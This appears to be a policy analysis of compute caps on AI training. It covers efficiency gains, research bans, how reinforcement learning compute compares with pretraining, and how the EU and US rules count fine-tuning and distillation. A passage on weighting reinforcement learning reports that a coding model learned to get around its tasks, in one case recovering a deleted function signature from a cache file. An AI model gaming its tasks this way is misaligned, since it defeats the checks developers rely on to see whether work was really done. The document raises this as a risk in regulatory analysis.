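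Scheduled reviews can work for a cap if they are frequent and lead to decisions. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling between reviews, so the cap needs a margin to cover the interval. With a review every six months, as Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU, that margin is about 1.7-fold at the threefold annual rate, 3.2-fold at the tenfold rate and 7.7-fold at the sixtyfold rate. With a yearly review, it equals the full annual rate. Erben and colleagues also warn that companies could time their projects and disclosures around a known schedule. On balance, they prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would build up its own knowledge and could react between reviews.

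The EU's experience shows how slow updating a threshold can be. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans to update its threshold, but the number hasn't changed since December 2023. The delay has mostly meant extra work for companies, but a cap left unchanged for the same three years while methods improved tenfold a year would now allow models as good as those that once took a thousand times as much compute.

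A formula could lower the cap automatically:

cap after t years = starting cap / g^t

A formula suits a cap better than it suits a trigger, because it lowers the number by default. In Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, the cap stays where it is unless someone proposes a cut and neither the United States nor China vetoes it. With a formula, the cap would fall unless both countries agreed to stop it. Developers would also know years ahead roughly what they could train.

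The difficulty is choosing g, because errors compound. If the formula assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. The reverse error would make it 37 times too low.

Regulators could correct g with measurements. Erben and colleagues say that experiments on efficiency at the scale of the leading models are too expensive for researchers to run, and ask whether regulators could pay for some. The experiments would be much cheaper under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, where a run costs around a million dollars. Every year, a government could train a model with the best known methods and measure how much compute it took to match a fixed set of scores.

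The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would provide further evidence, because inspectors would see the code and data for every declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could ask for versions of the model. They expect this to keep the coalition's technical body "(somewhat) up to date" with progress that happens despite the rules. However, developers would have a reason to understate their efficiency, since good results would lower the cap for everyone. The body would also learn nothing from undeclared runs.

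Neither a formula nor a twice-yearly review can deal with a sudden jump in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year. Such jumps are a good reason for the emergency power in their agreement, which lets the director lower the cap immediately for thirty days. The power also covers the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. A cap probably needs a formula for the ordinary decline in compute needed, frequent reviews to correct the formula, and an emergency power for breakthroughs.

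### How low can a cap go?

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP and leave the range below 10^22 to hobbyists and small research groups, so the cap could fall a hundredfold before it reached that range. If the cap fell as fast as methods improved, this would take about four years at threefold a year, two years at tenfold and a little over a year at sixtyfold.

Enforcement also has to cover ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues explain that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors monitor must fall threefold a year too. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites would fall to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years. At the tenfold rate, it would fall to one chip in about 14 months. They accept that even the starting limit might have to be lower, for example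 eight chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Small facilities look much like other commercial buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. Tracking newly made chips and supervising known sites remain more effective, because inspectors can follow individual chips and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But these measures do nothing about chips already hidden when the agreement began.

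Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if progress continues unchecked, limits on compute would probably become unworkable eventually, for example when a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The lowest workable cap therefore depends partly on how much surveillance people will accept. None of these papers gives a figure for that cap. About 10^22 FLOP is a reasonable guess, because below that level the agreement would start to require inspections of ordinary users.

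Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard each would be to reverse. Recovering from losing track of chips would be difficult, but reversing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible, because nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. Governments may also get no clear warning before they lose the option of a cap. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, starting with cheap steps such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them.

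The argument is strongest if the compute needed for dangerous capabilities keeps falling at a steady rate all the way down to very small runs. But many of the most important methods have helped small runs much less than large ones, so the decline might slow before home computers could train dangerous models. Unless the decline stopped altogether, this would only postpone the problem. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that training could still become much more efficient.

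### Restricting research into better methods

If governments can't keep lowering the cap indefinitely, they could try to reduce g. Barnett thinks that restraining progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on AI research. That seems too pessimistic for a cap set well below the dangerous level, which could last for years by the formula above, but it is about right for a cap set close to that level.

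Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their agreement would restrict four kinds: better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't make AI more capable in general. An international office would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that researchers could do it under supervision.

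They give three reasons. Steady progress in training efficiency would force the cap lower and lower. A breakthrough could undermine it with little warning. Researchers might also find an entirely different way of building AI that needs so much less compute that no limit on compute would help much.

The agreement's approved list of training methods reinforces the ban. Inspectors from both the United States and China would check the code of every run above 10^22 FLOP against the list and approve the run in writing. This would keep efficiency almost constant for developers who obey the rules, even if researchers elsewhere discovered better methods. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

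To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. Precedents for restricting research include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and the voluntary limits on genetic engineering that biologists agreed to at Asilomar in 1975.

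These comparisons give more reason to think governments can pass such rules than to think the rules would work. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials as well as knowledge, whereas a better training method is only an idea and some code, and millions of people have at least basic skills in the field. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach unnoticed. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments might refuse to let inspectors into secret state programmes. Governments would then suspect each other of cheating even if none were.

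AI that can do research is a bigger problem. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption looks weaker now that METR has attributed most of Anthropic's continuing speed-up in 2026 to AI doing research. If it no longer holds, a research ban would also require governments to monitor what people use existing models for, which is the kind of intrusion the agreement is meant to avoid.

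### Would a cap slow research by itself?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow their progress without a separate ban. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all of the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

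Developing these innovations often took very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single training run at the lowest proposed cap would use 25,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could test without training a model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

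Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 (on the order of 10^21 FLOP), and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement in methods.

The proposed caps would probably restrict research even less than these results suggest. Barnett's limit covers all the operations a researcher uses over a period, whereas the proposals cap each training run separately. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, a laboratory could run a hundred experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Researchers would also learn to use less compute, for example by working with smaller models and stopping unpromising experiments early.

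Other limitations of the study suggest, by contrast, that caps could slow research more than it found. It leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that methods work at large scale, which can take far more compute than the experiments in the original paper. It covers only pretraining and only methods found in two open models. It also counts every innovation equally, although some matter far more than others. Giving more weight to the important ones probably wouldn't strengthen the case that caps slow research, since the transformer was one of the most important innovations and one of those that took the least compute to develop.

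However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Limits at those levels might then slow progress. But the trend may partly reflect researchers having more compute available, in which case they could manage with less.

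### Do large runs drive the progress?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful about caps. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* starts from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most important methods save more compute in larger runs. Some past efficiency gains therefore came from growing compute budgets, and a cap would stop further gains of that kind.

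Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results for 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much holding compute fixed would slow efficiency gains. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, a cap with a tenfold margin would last about three and a half years instead of a little under two. Forethought concludes that a research ban is less necessary under a cap than Scher and colleagues suppose.

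Future progress may be even slower than the lower figure. Nearly all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch to the transformer, and it would have been far slower without a change of similar importance. Other research that Forethought cites suggests that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model on each token, also help larger runs more than smaller ones, although Gundlach and colleagues treated their benefit as constant.

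However, 10^18 FLOP is a million times less than the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, and methods that help little at the smaller scale could still help a great deal at the larger one. The estimates also cover only pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale as well, but has no conclusive evidence. Some methods may even work best in small runs. One paper found that filtering the training data helps when compute is scarce but not when it is plentiful. A cap would encourage researchers to look for more such methods.

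Even if Forethought is right, the effect matters more for a short pause than for a long one. If training efficiency doubled every 13 months, a cap meant to last 20 years would still need a margin of about 360,000-fold. A cap with a generous margin might not need a research ban during a pause of three or four years, but over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, it would need either a ban or many further cuts.

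Forethought's argument also implies that researchers are more likely to find a good method as training runs grow, because the method's advantage becomes so large that even a poor version of it stands out. This matters for plans that would let runs keep growing while governments slow down research. Forethought mentions one, *AI 2040*, in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. A research ban is most necessary when there is no cap, but it is also least effective then.

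### Unused progress under a cap

If research continues under a cap, developers will build up methods that they can't use at full scale. Suppose governments cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP threefold a year for five years, to match gains in training efficiency. The cap would fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the best legal models would be no more capable than at the start. But anyone who then trained a model with 10^24 FLOP would have 243 times as much effective compute as the original cap allowed.

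More efficient training makes the agreement more fragile the longer it lasts. A country that broke it could reach a dangerous capability with far fewer chips, or in far less time, than at the beginning, so the others would have less time to respond. Chips that governments allow for running existing models would add to the danger. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the coalition limit annual chip production.

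Methods that work better at scale would make the jump larger still. Forethought gives the example of a method that triples efficiency today but might improve it a hundredfold once developers can use more compute. By Forethought's figures, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 28-fold at 10^17, which is about 2.2-fold growth for each tenfold increase in compute. The figures in Ho's review imply slightly faster growth. At Forethought's rate, a new method that tripled efficiency at 10^24 FLOP would improve it about thirtyfold at 10^27.

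OpenAI's sudden progress in pretraining in 2026 may be a small example of this, if gw is right that the company applied two years of improvements together. A cap could delay the use of new methods for much longer, and for every developer at once.

The jump might be smaller than these figures, because developers would not have tested the new methods in large runs and some would fail at that scale. A research ban would also leave developers with fewer new methods to apply. But some risk would remain, since researchers could quickly make the delayed discoveries once they had more compute, and those discoveries could then have a greater effect.

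For these reasons, ending a cap safely would take as much planning as imposing one. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. It could raise the limit in small steps and test each model before training the next. The steps would have to be smaller than one would choose from the compute figures alone, because the first large run would benefit from every method discovered since the cap began.

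## Does a unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning count the same as one spent on pretraining?

Most rules count a unit of reinforcement learning compute the same as a unit of pretraining compute, but the two have rarely added the same amount of capability. When developers first used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, each operation seems to have added far more capability than an extra operation of pretraining would have. That advantage shrinks as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, and it may disappear once reinforcement learning takes about a quarter of all training compute.

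### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a coding-tool company, describes for a programming model. The model makes several separate attempts at a coding task. A scoring system rewards each attempt for qualities such as correctness and brevity. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

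Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, the same as any forward pass. Learning from it takes about 6 more, as in pretraining. If the program learns once from every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the compute. If it learns from only one attempt in eight, generation accounts for nearly three quarters. Scoring can take little compute when it only involves running tests, but it takes more when another model acts as the judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats scoring as a separate item in the compute budget for this reason.

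Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports reinforcement learning attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single score for all that text gives little information about which step went wrong, whereas in pretraining the model gets feedback on every token.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as much chip time during reinforcement learning. An inspector who converted chip-hours into FLOP at the pretraining rate would therefore overestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning by a factor of about two.

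### Why the base model matters

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its attempts only if some score better than others. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem and the scoring system marks them right or wrong. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is an 81% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 0.1% chance, there is only a 1.6% chance that at least one succeeds, and nearly all the compute goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing. Pretraining raises the model's success rate from the second level to the first.

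In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to test how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Cursor also found that lower loss predicted better results from reinforcement learning in a 30-billion-parameter programming model.

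These experiments are small, but they make it hard to separate the contributions of reinforcement learning and pretraining to capability, because part of the benefit of pretraining appears only after reinforcement learning. Pachocki goes further and describes other training methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

Shen and colleagues' results only partly support that view. On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also brought out correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, though it reinforced some wrong moves too. The larger models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first try, but hardly any better at solving it at least once in 16 tries. Cursor's programming model improved on both kinds of measure, so the chess result may not hold for larger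 models or other tasks. Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, that could matter a great deal in long tasks, where a single mistake can ruin the result.

### The early evidence from o1 and R1-Zero

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that a plain sum of FLOP was becoming a worse guide to capability. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how the law counted the rest.

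OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. One estimate is that o1's extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that spending the same amount on further pretraining would have made almost no difference.

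The scaling law supports the second point. With the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected fit, 10% more pretraining compute cuts the reducible loss by only about 1.7%. The estimate of o1's compute is much less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure and Epoch AI was also guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3. A fifth more pretraining could not plausibly have raised the score nearly as much.

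Both examples come from subjects where a computer can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning is especially well suited to such subjects, so the examples are poor evidence of its value for writing or general knowledge.

### Better training or longer thinking?

The gains attributed to training in these comparisons also depend on extra computation at the time of use, when reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer.

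Toby Ord argues that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain. In one comparison, a reasoning model beat its base model when both used the same number of tokens, but it improved much more when it used chains of thought about 30 times as long. The base model couldn't have made good use of so many tokens, so the larger gain still required training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking time in the wider record, because developers increased both over the same few months. Reasoning models scored higher as soon as they appeared, and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. The faster progress was mainly in mathematics and programming. One of the paper's four measures, which gives models only five tries at unusual machine-learning tasks and no outside tools, showed no acceleration,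 but it had little data from before reasoning models.

The distinction matters for a cap mainly because longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model. That cost could limit how widely people use a dangerous ability at first, but probably not for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A regulator would therefore do better to judge a model by what it can do with plenty of thinking time.

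### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning now?

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has clearly grown since o1, but no leading developer appears to have published the figure for a 2026 model. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind analysis found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. It started at just under 10% of pretraining compute, so one more tenfold increase would have brought the two nearly level. Judging by a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Ord thinks xAI had reached that point with that model. By January 2026, industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) were attributing major capability gains to the growth in reinforcement learning.

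The clearest figure from a developer in 2026 is much higher. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning, and the rest went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But the 85% includes further pretraining on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. A company that adapts another company's model is also likely to spend a larger share of the total compute on these later stages than one that trains its own model from scratch.

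Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share for their chess models rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Their largest simulated budget was 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the lowest proposed cap, so this is only weak evidence about what leading developers do.

### Have the returns fallen?

Each unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning probably adds less capability than it did in 2024, because developers now use much more of it. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes the best-known version of this argument, using OpenAI's charts for o1 and later models. On an AIME benchmark, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, matching the improvement from thinking time through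 reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much of it.

Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total because developers started from a very small amount. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that large further increases would soon be impractical.

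Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord roughly estimated that getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in the compute spent on it.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence was too thin for such precise conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1's. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the budget.

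The study was *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the highest rate the method can reach, C is the compute spent and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B determines how quickly the rate rises. The middle of this curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which fits what Ord found. Near the top, even a tenfold increase in compute raises the success rate only a little.

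But that ceiling applies to one model learning one set of tasks, and developers can add harder or different ones. When Composer 2.5 began to get most of its training problems right, Cursor selected and created harder tasks, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. Composer 2.5 started from the same base model as its predecessor and scored 63% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, up from 52%. Cursor doesn't say how much compute increased, so the gain per FLOP is unknown.

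Ord also believed that pretraining had stalled, which would have left developers with few other ways to turn compute into capability. OpenAI's loss figures, which Cotra and Denain analysed in November 2026, suggest that pretraining kept improving over the past year. If Shen and colleagues' results hold for large models, better pretraining should also have made reinforcement learning more productive. Ord may therefore be right that each extra operation adds less capability when the base model and the method stay the same, but too pessimistic about progress when both keep improving.

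### Two models with the same total

Ord's estimate makes it possible to compare the two kinds of compute, at least roughly. Suppose that each tenfold increase in either one adds a fixed amount of capability, and that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds a third as much as one in pretraining:

capability = log₁₀(P) + ⅓ × log₁₀(R)

An extra operation of reinforcement learning adds P/(3R) times as much capability as an extra operation of pretraining, where P is the pretraining compute and R the reinforcement learning compute, both in FLOP. This comes from differentiating capability with respect to P and R, with one unit of capability defined as the gain from ten times as much pretraining.

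| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Value of one more operation of reinforcement learning, in operations of pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1% as much | 33 |
| 10% as much | 3.3 |
| One third as much | 1 |
| Equal | 0.33 |

The best split is the one at which a unit of compute is worth the same in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, and it puts a quarter of the total into reinforcement learning. That share is within the 20% to 28% that Shen and colleagues found, though the agreement may be a coincidence. If better methods have doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, its best share rises to 40%.

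Suppose models A and B each use 10^24 FLOP, but A spends 1% of it on reinforcement learning and B spends 25%. By the formula, B is ahead by 0.35 units, and A would need about 1.8 times as much total compute to catch up without changing its split. A model that spent 75% of the same total on reinforcement learning would be about as capable as A.

Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ in capability, but the difference is modest beside the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among developers. The difference grows when very little of the compute goes to reinforcement learning. With a share of 0.1%, a model would need about 3.2 times as much compute to match B. The formula breaks down at a share of zero, where it gives a capability of minus infinity.

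It also reduces capability to a single number. Model A would probably know slightly more, while model B would be better at mathematics, programming and long tasks, and the sum doesn't show which kind of model a developer has built. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar problem with pretraining loss, which was about the same for GPT-4o and o3 although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

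### A lower cap or a weighted sum?

The simplest remedy is to keep the plain sum and set the cap lower. Developers under a cap would look for the best split, so a regulator needs to know what a run with that split can achieve. If the evidence for a cap came from older models that used 1% of their compute for reinforcement learning, the formula suggests dividing the cap by 1.8, or by 3.2 if they used 0.1%. Each correction is less than a year of progress at Ho's rate of tenfold a year. Some estimates of efficiency already include gains from better post-training, so a regulator who used them would have to avoid counting those gains twice.

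A weighted sum would count each operation of reinforcement learning as several operations of pretraining, but no fixed weight is right. In the table, the correct weight falls from 33 to a third as reinforcement learning compute grows from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute. The weight also depends on the method and the tasks. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the results of reinforcement learning depend on both total compute and how the base model interacts with the training problems.

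A weight would also achieve little that a lower cap couldn't. Under the formula, developers would put a quarter of their counted budget into reinforcement learning whatever the weight. With a weight of 33, they would do one thirty-third as much reinforcement learning as with a weight of 1, and the best legal model would be about as capable as under a plain cap 2.4 times lower. The weight would make the rule more complicated and give companies a number to dispute.

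The case for counting reinforcement learning compute more heavily is better if reinforcement learning brings dangers of its own. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 learned to get around its tasks instead of solving them as intended. In one case it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. A government worried about models that pursue goals in unintended ways might want to discourage reinforcement learning even where it adds no more capability than pretraining. The extra weight would then be a judgement about risk, and regulators shouldn't present it as a measure of capability.

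### A separate limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training mainly because a lower cap on new training runs does nothing about models that already exist. The separate limit would make little difference for new models. A developer at the overall cap of 10^24 FLOP could still spend 10% of it on reinforcement learning. By the formula, restricting reinforcement learning to that share would reduce capability only about as much as lowering the overall cap by 9%.

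The limit's effect on old models would depend on their previous training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used more than six times the proposed limit, so the limit would have stopped it about 15% of the way through. But early training brings the largest gains. If R1-Zero's score rose with compute at the rate Ord found for o1, about 16 points for each tenfold increase, stopping there would have lost it only about 14 of the 61 points it gained. Preventing most of the gain would require a far lower limit. A model that has already had 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would gain almost nothing from another 10^23, unless its developer used that compute to teach a skill that earlier training had neglected.

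Compute limits would be harder to enforce on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Reinforcement learning does both, and generating attempts looks like ordinary use of a model. A developer could generate attempts on chips approved for serving customers and update the model elsewhere. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which should include the attempts, but inspectors would still need to trace where the training data came from.

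The draft counts operations either in full or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't reduce the count by generating attempts in a less precise format.

For new models, a lower cap on the unweighted sum of training compute is probably the best of the three remedies, because it doesn't require estimating how much each stage contributes. Existing models also need a separate limit, and 10^23 FLOP looks too high for those that have had little or no reinforcement learning.

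## How should fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data be counted?

A cap should count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including the training of any teacher model whose outputs it learned to imitate. Most current rules leave out the teacher's training, so a developer can transfer much of a high-compute model's ability to a student with a low official compute count. The same student could be counted at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP under one rule and above 10^26 under another.

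### How the rules differ

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to count compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

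Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower rule for the 10^25 threshold, which would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. The second condition covers generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but not generating a stored collection of synthetic text, because a developer could use that text to train any model.

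The American laws are less detailed. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. Neither law mentions teacher models or synthetic data. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, added pretraining and post-training compute together but left out synthetic data, according to Epoch AI.

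Aguirre's rule, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, is the broadest. It defines training compute as every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the finished model. This includes computations by other models that supplied data, and the training of those models. The count goes back no further than the point where a person significantly changed the input.

The table applies these general definitions to some cases that the documents don't discuss by name.

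| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 line | Erben and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's further training of its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's fine-tuning | New provider if above one third of the original compute | Yes, added to the original | No rule | Yes, added to the original | Yes, added to the original |
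| Running a teacher to train a student | Yes, unless the outputs are public | Yes for token probabilities, no for reusable text | No | No rule | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No | No | No | No rule | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No | No | No rule | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No | No | No rule | Yes, unless a person changed it significantly |
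| Filtering data with a model | Probably | No | No rule | No rule | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Only if it and the main model shape each other | No | No rule | Yes |
| Merging several models | Sum of their training | Shared base once, plus each branch | No rule | No rule | Sum of their training |
| Discarded experiments | No | No | No rule | No rule | No, if a person discarded them |

California may fill some of the gaps. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three favour a narrow count, because a developer knows much more about its own training runs than about how its data was produced.

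A regulator also needs to count compute the same way it was counted in the estimates used to set the cap. Epoch AI's estimates of a model's compute include pretraining and post-training, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a government based a cap on those estimates and then enforced it using Aguirre's count, the cap would be stricter than the government intended.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

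When a developer continues to train its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission roughly defines a significant change as one that used more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. If the base model was in the stricter systemic-risk class, the new model is too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

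The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to process with a larger model. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might exceed it, but that can change quickly. By Cursor's figures, its own training of Composer 2.5 took nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot's training of the base model.

The one-third rule can miss modifications that matter a great deal. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so it would have fallen below the threshold if another company had done it. The Commission could still call the change significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. A cap would not allow that discretion unless its drafters included it.

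According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of the vetoed bill SB 1047 would have had a state body set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, starting in 2027. That body could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold after a result like R1-Zero's without changing the main one.

### An unknown base model

A company often can't find out how much compute went into the model it is modifying. If it can't make an estimate either, the European Commission replaces the missing figure with one of its own thresholds:

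- If the base model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fallback values are usually strict. If a base model took an undisclosed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a third of that would be 10^26, or 30 times the fallback. Companies that build on a model therefore usually face a lower threshold when its developer keeps the compute secret. The fallback could be too generous only for an unusual base model, such as one that the Commission placed in the stricter class although it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

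Under a cap, an equivalent rule would treat a base model whose training compute is unknown as having used the full allowance. Nobody could then train it further unless its developer disclosed that compute or the rules gave old models a separate allowance, like the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training.

### Several small modifications

Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and two companies modify it in turn, each adding 2.5 × 10^24. Each modification uses less than a third of the original compute, so neither company becomes a provider under the rough test. The final model's training has taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no company clearly has to notify the Commission.

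If each company may measure its increase against the model it received, a chain of ten modifications, each just below the one-third line, would multiply total training compute almost 18-fold, since (4/3)^10 is about 17.8. The guidelines don't specify which model in a chain counts as the original. Erben and colleagues would avoid the problem by adding together the compute for the original training and the enhancement when different companies carry them out, and requiring notification once the sum is reasonably certain to pass the threshold.

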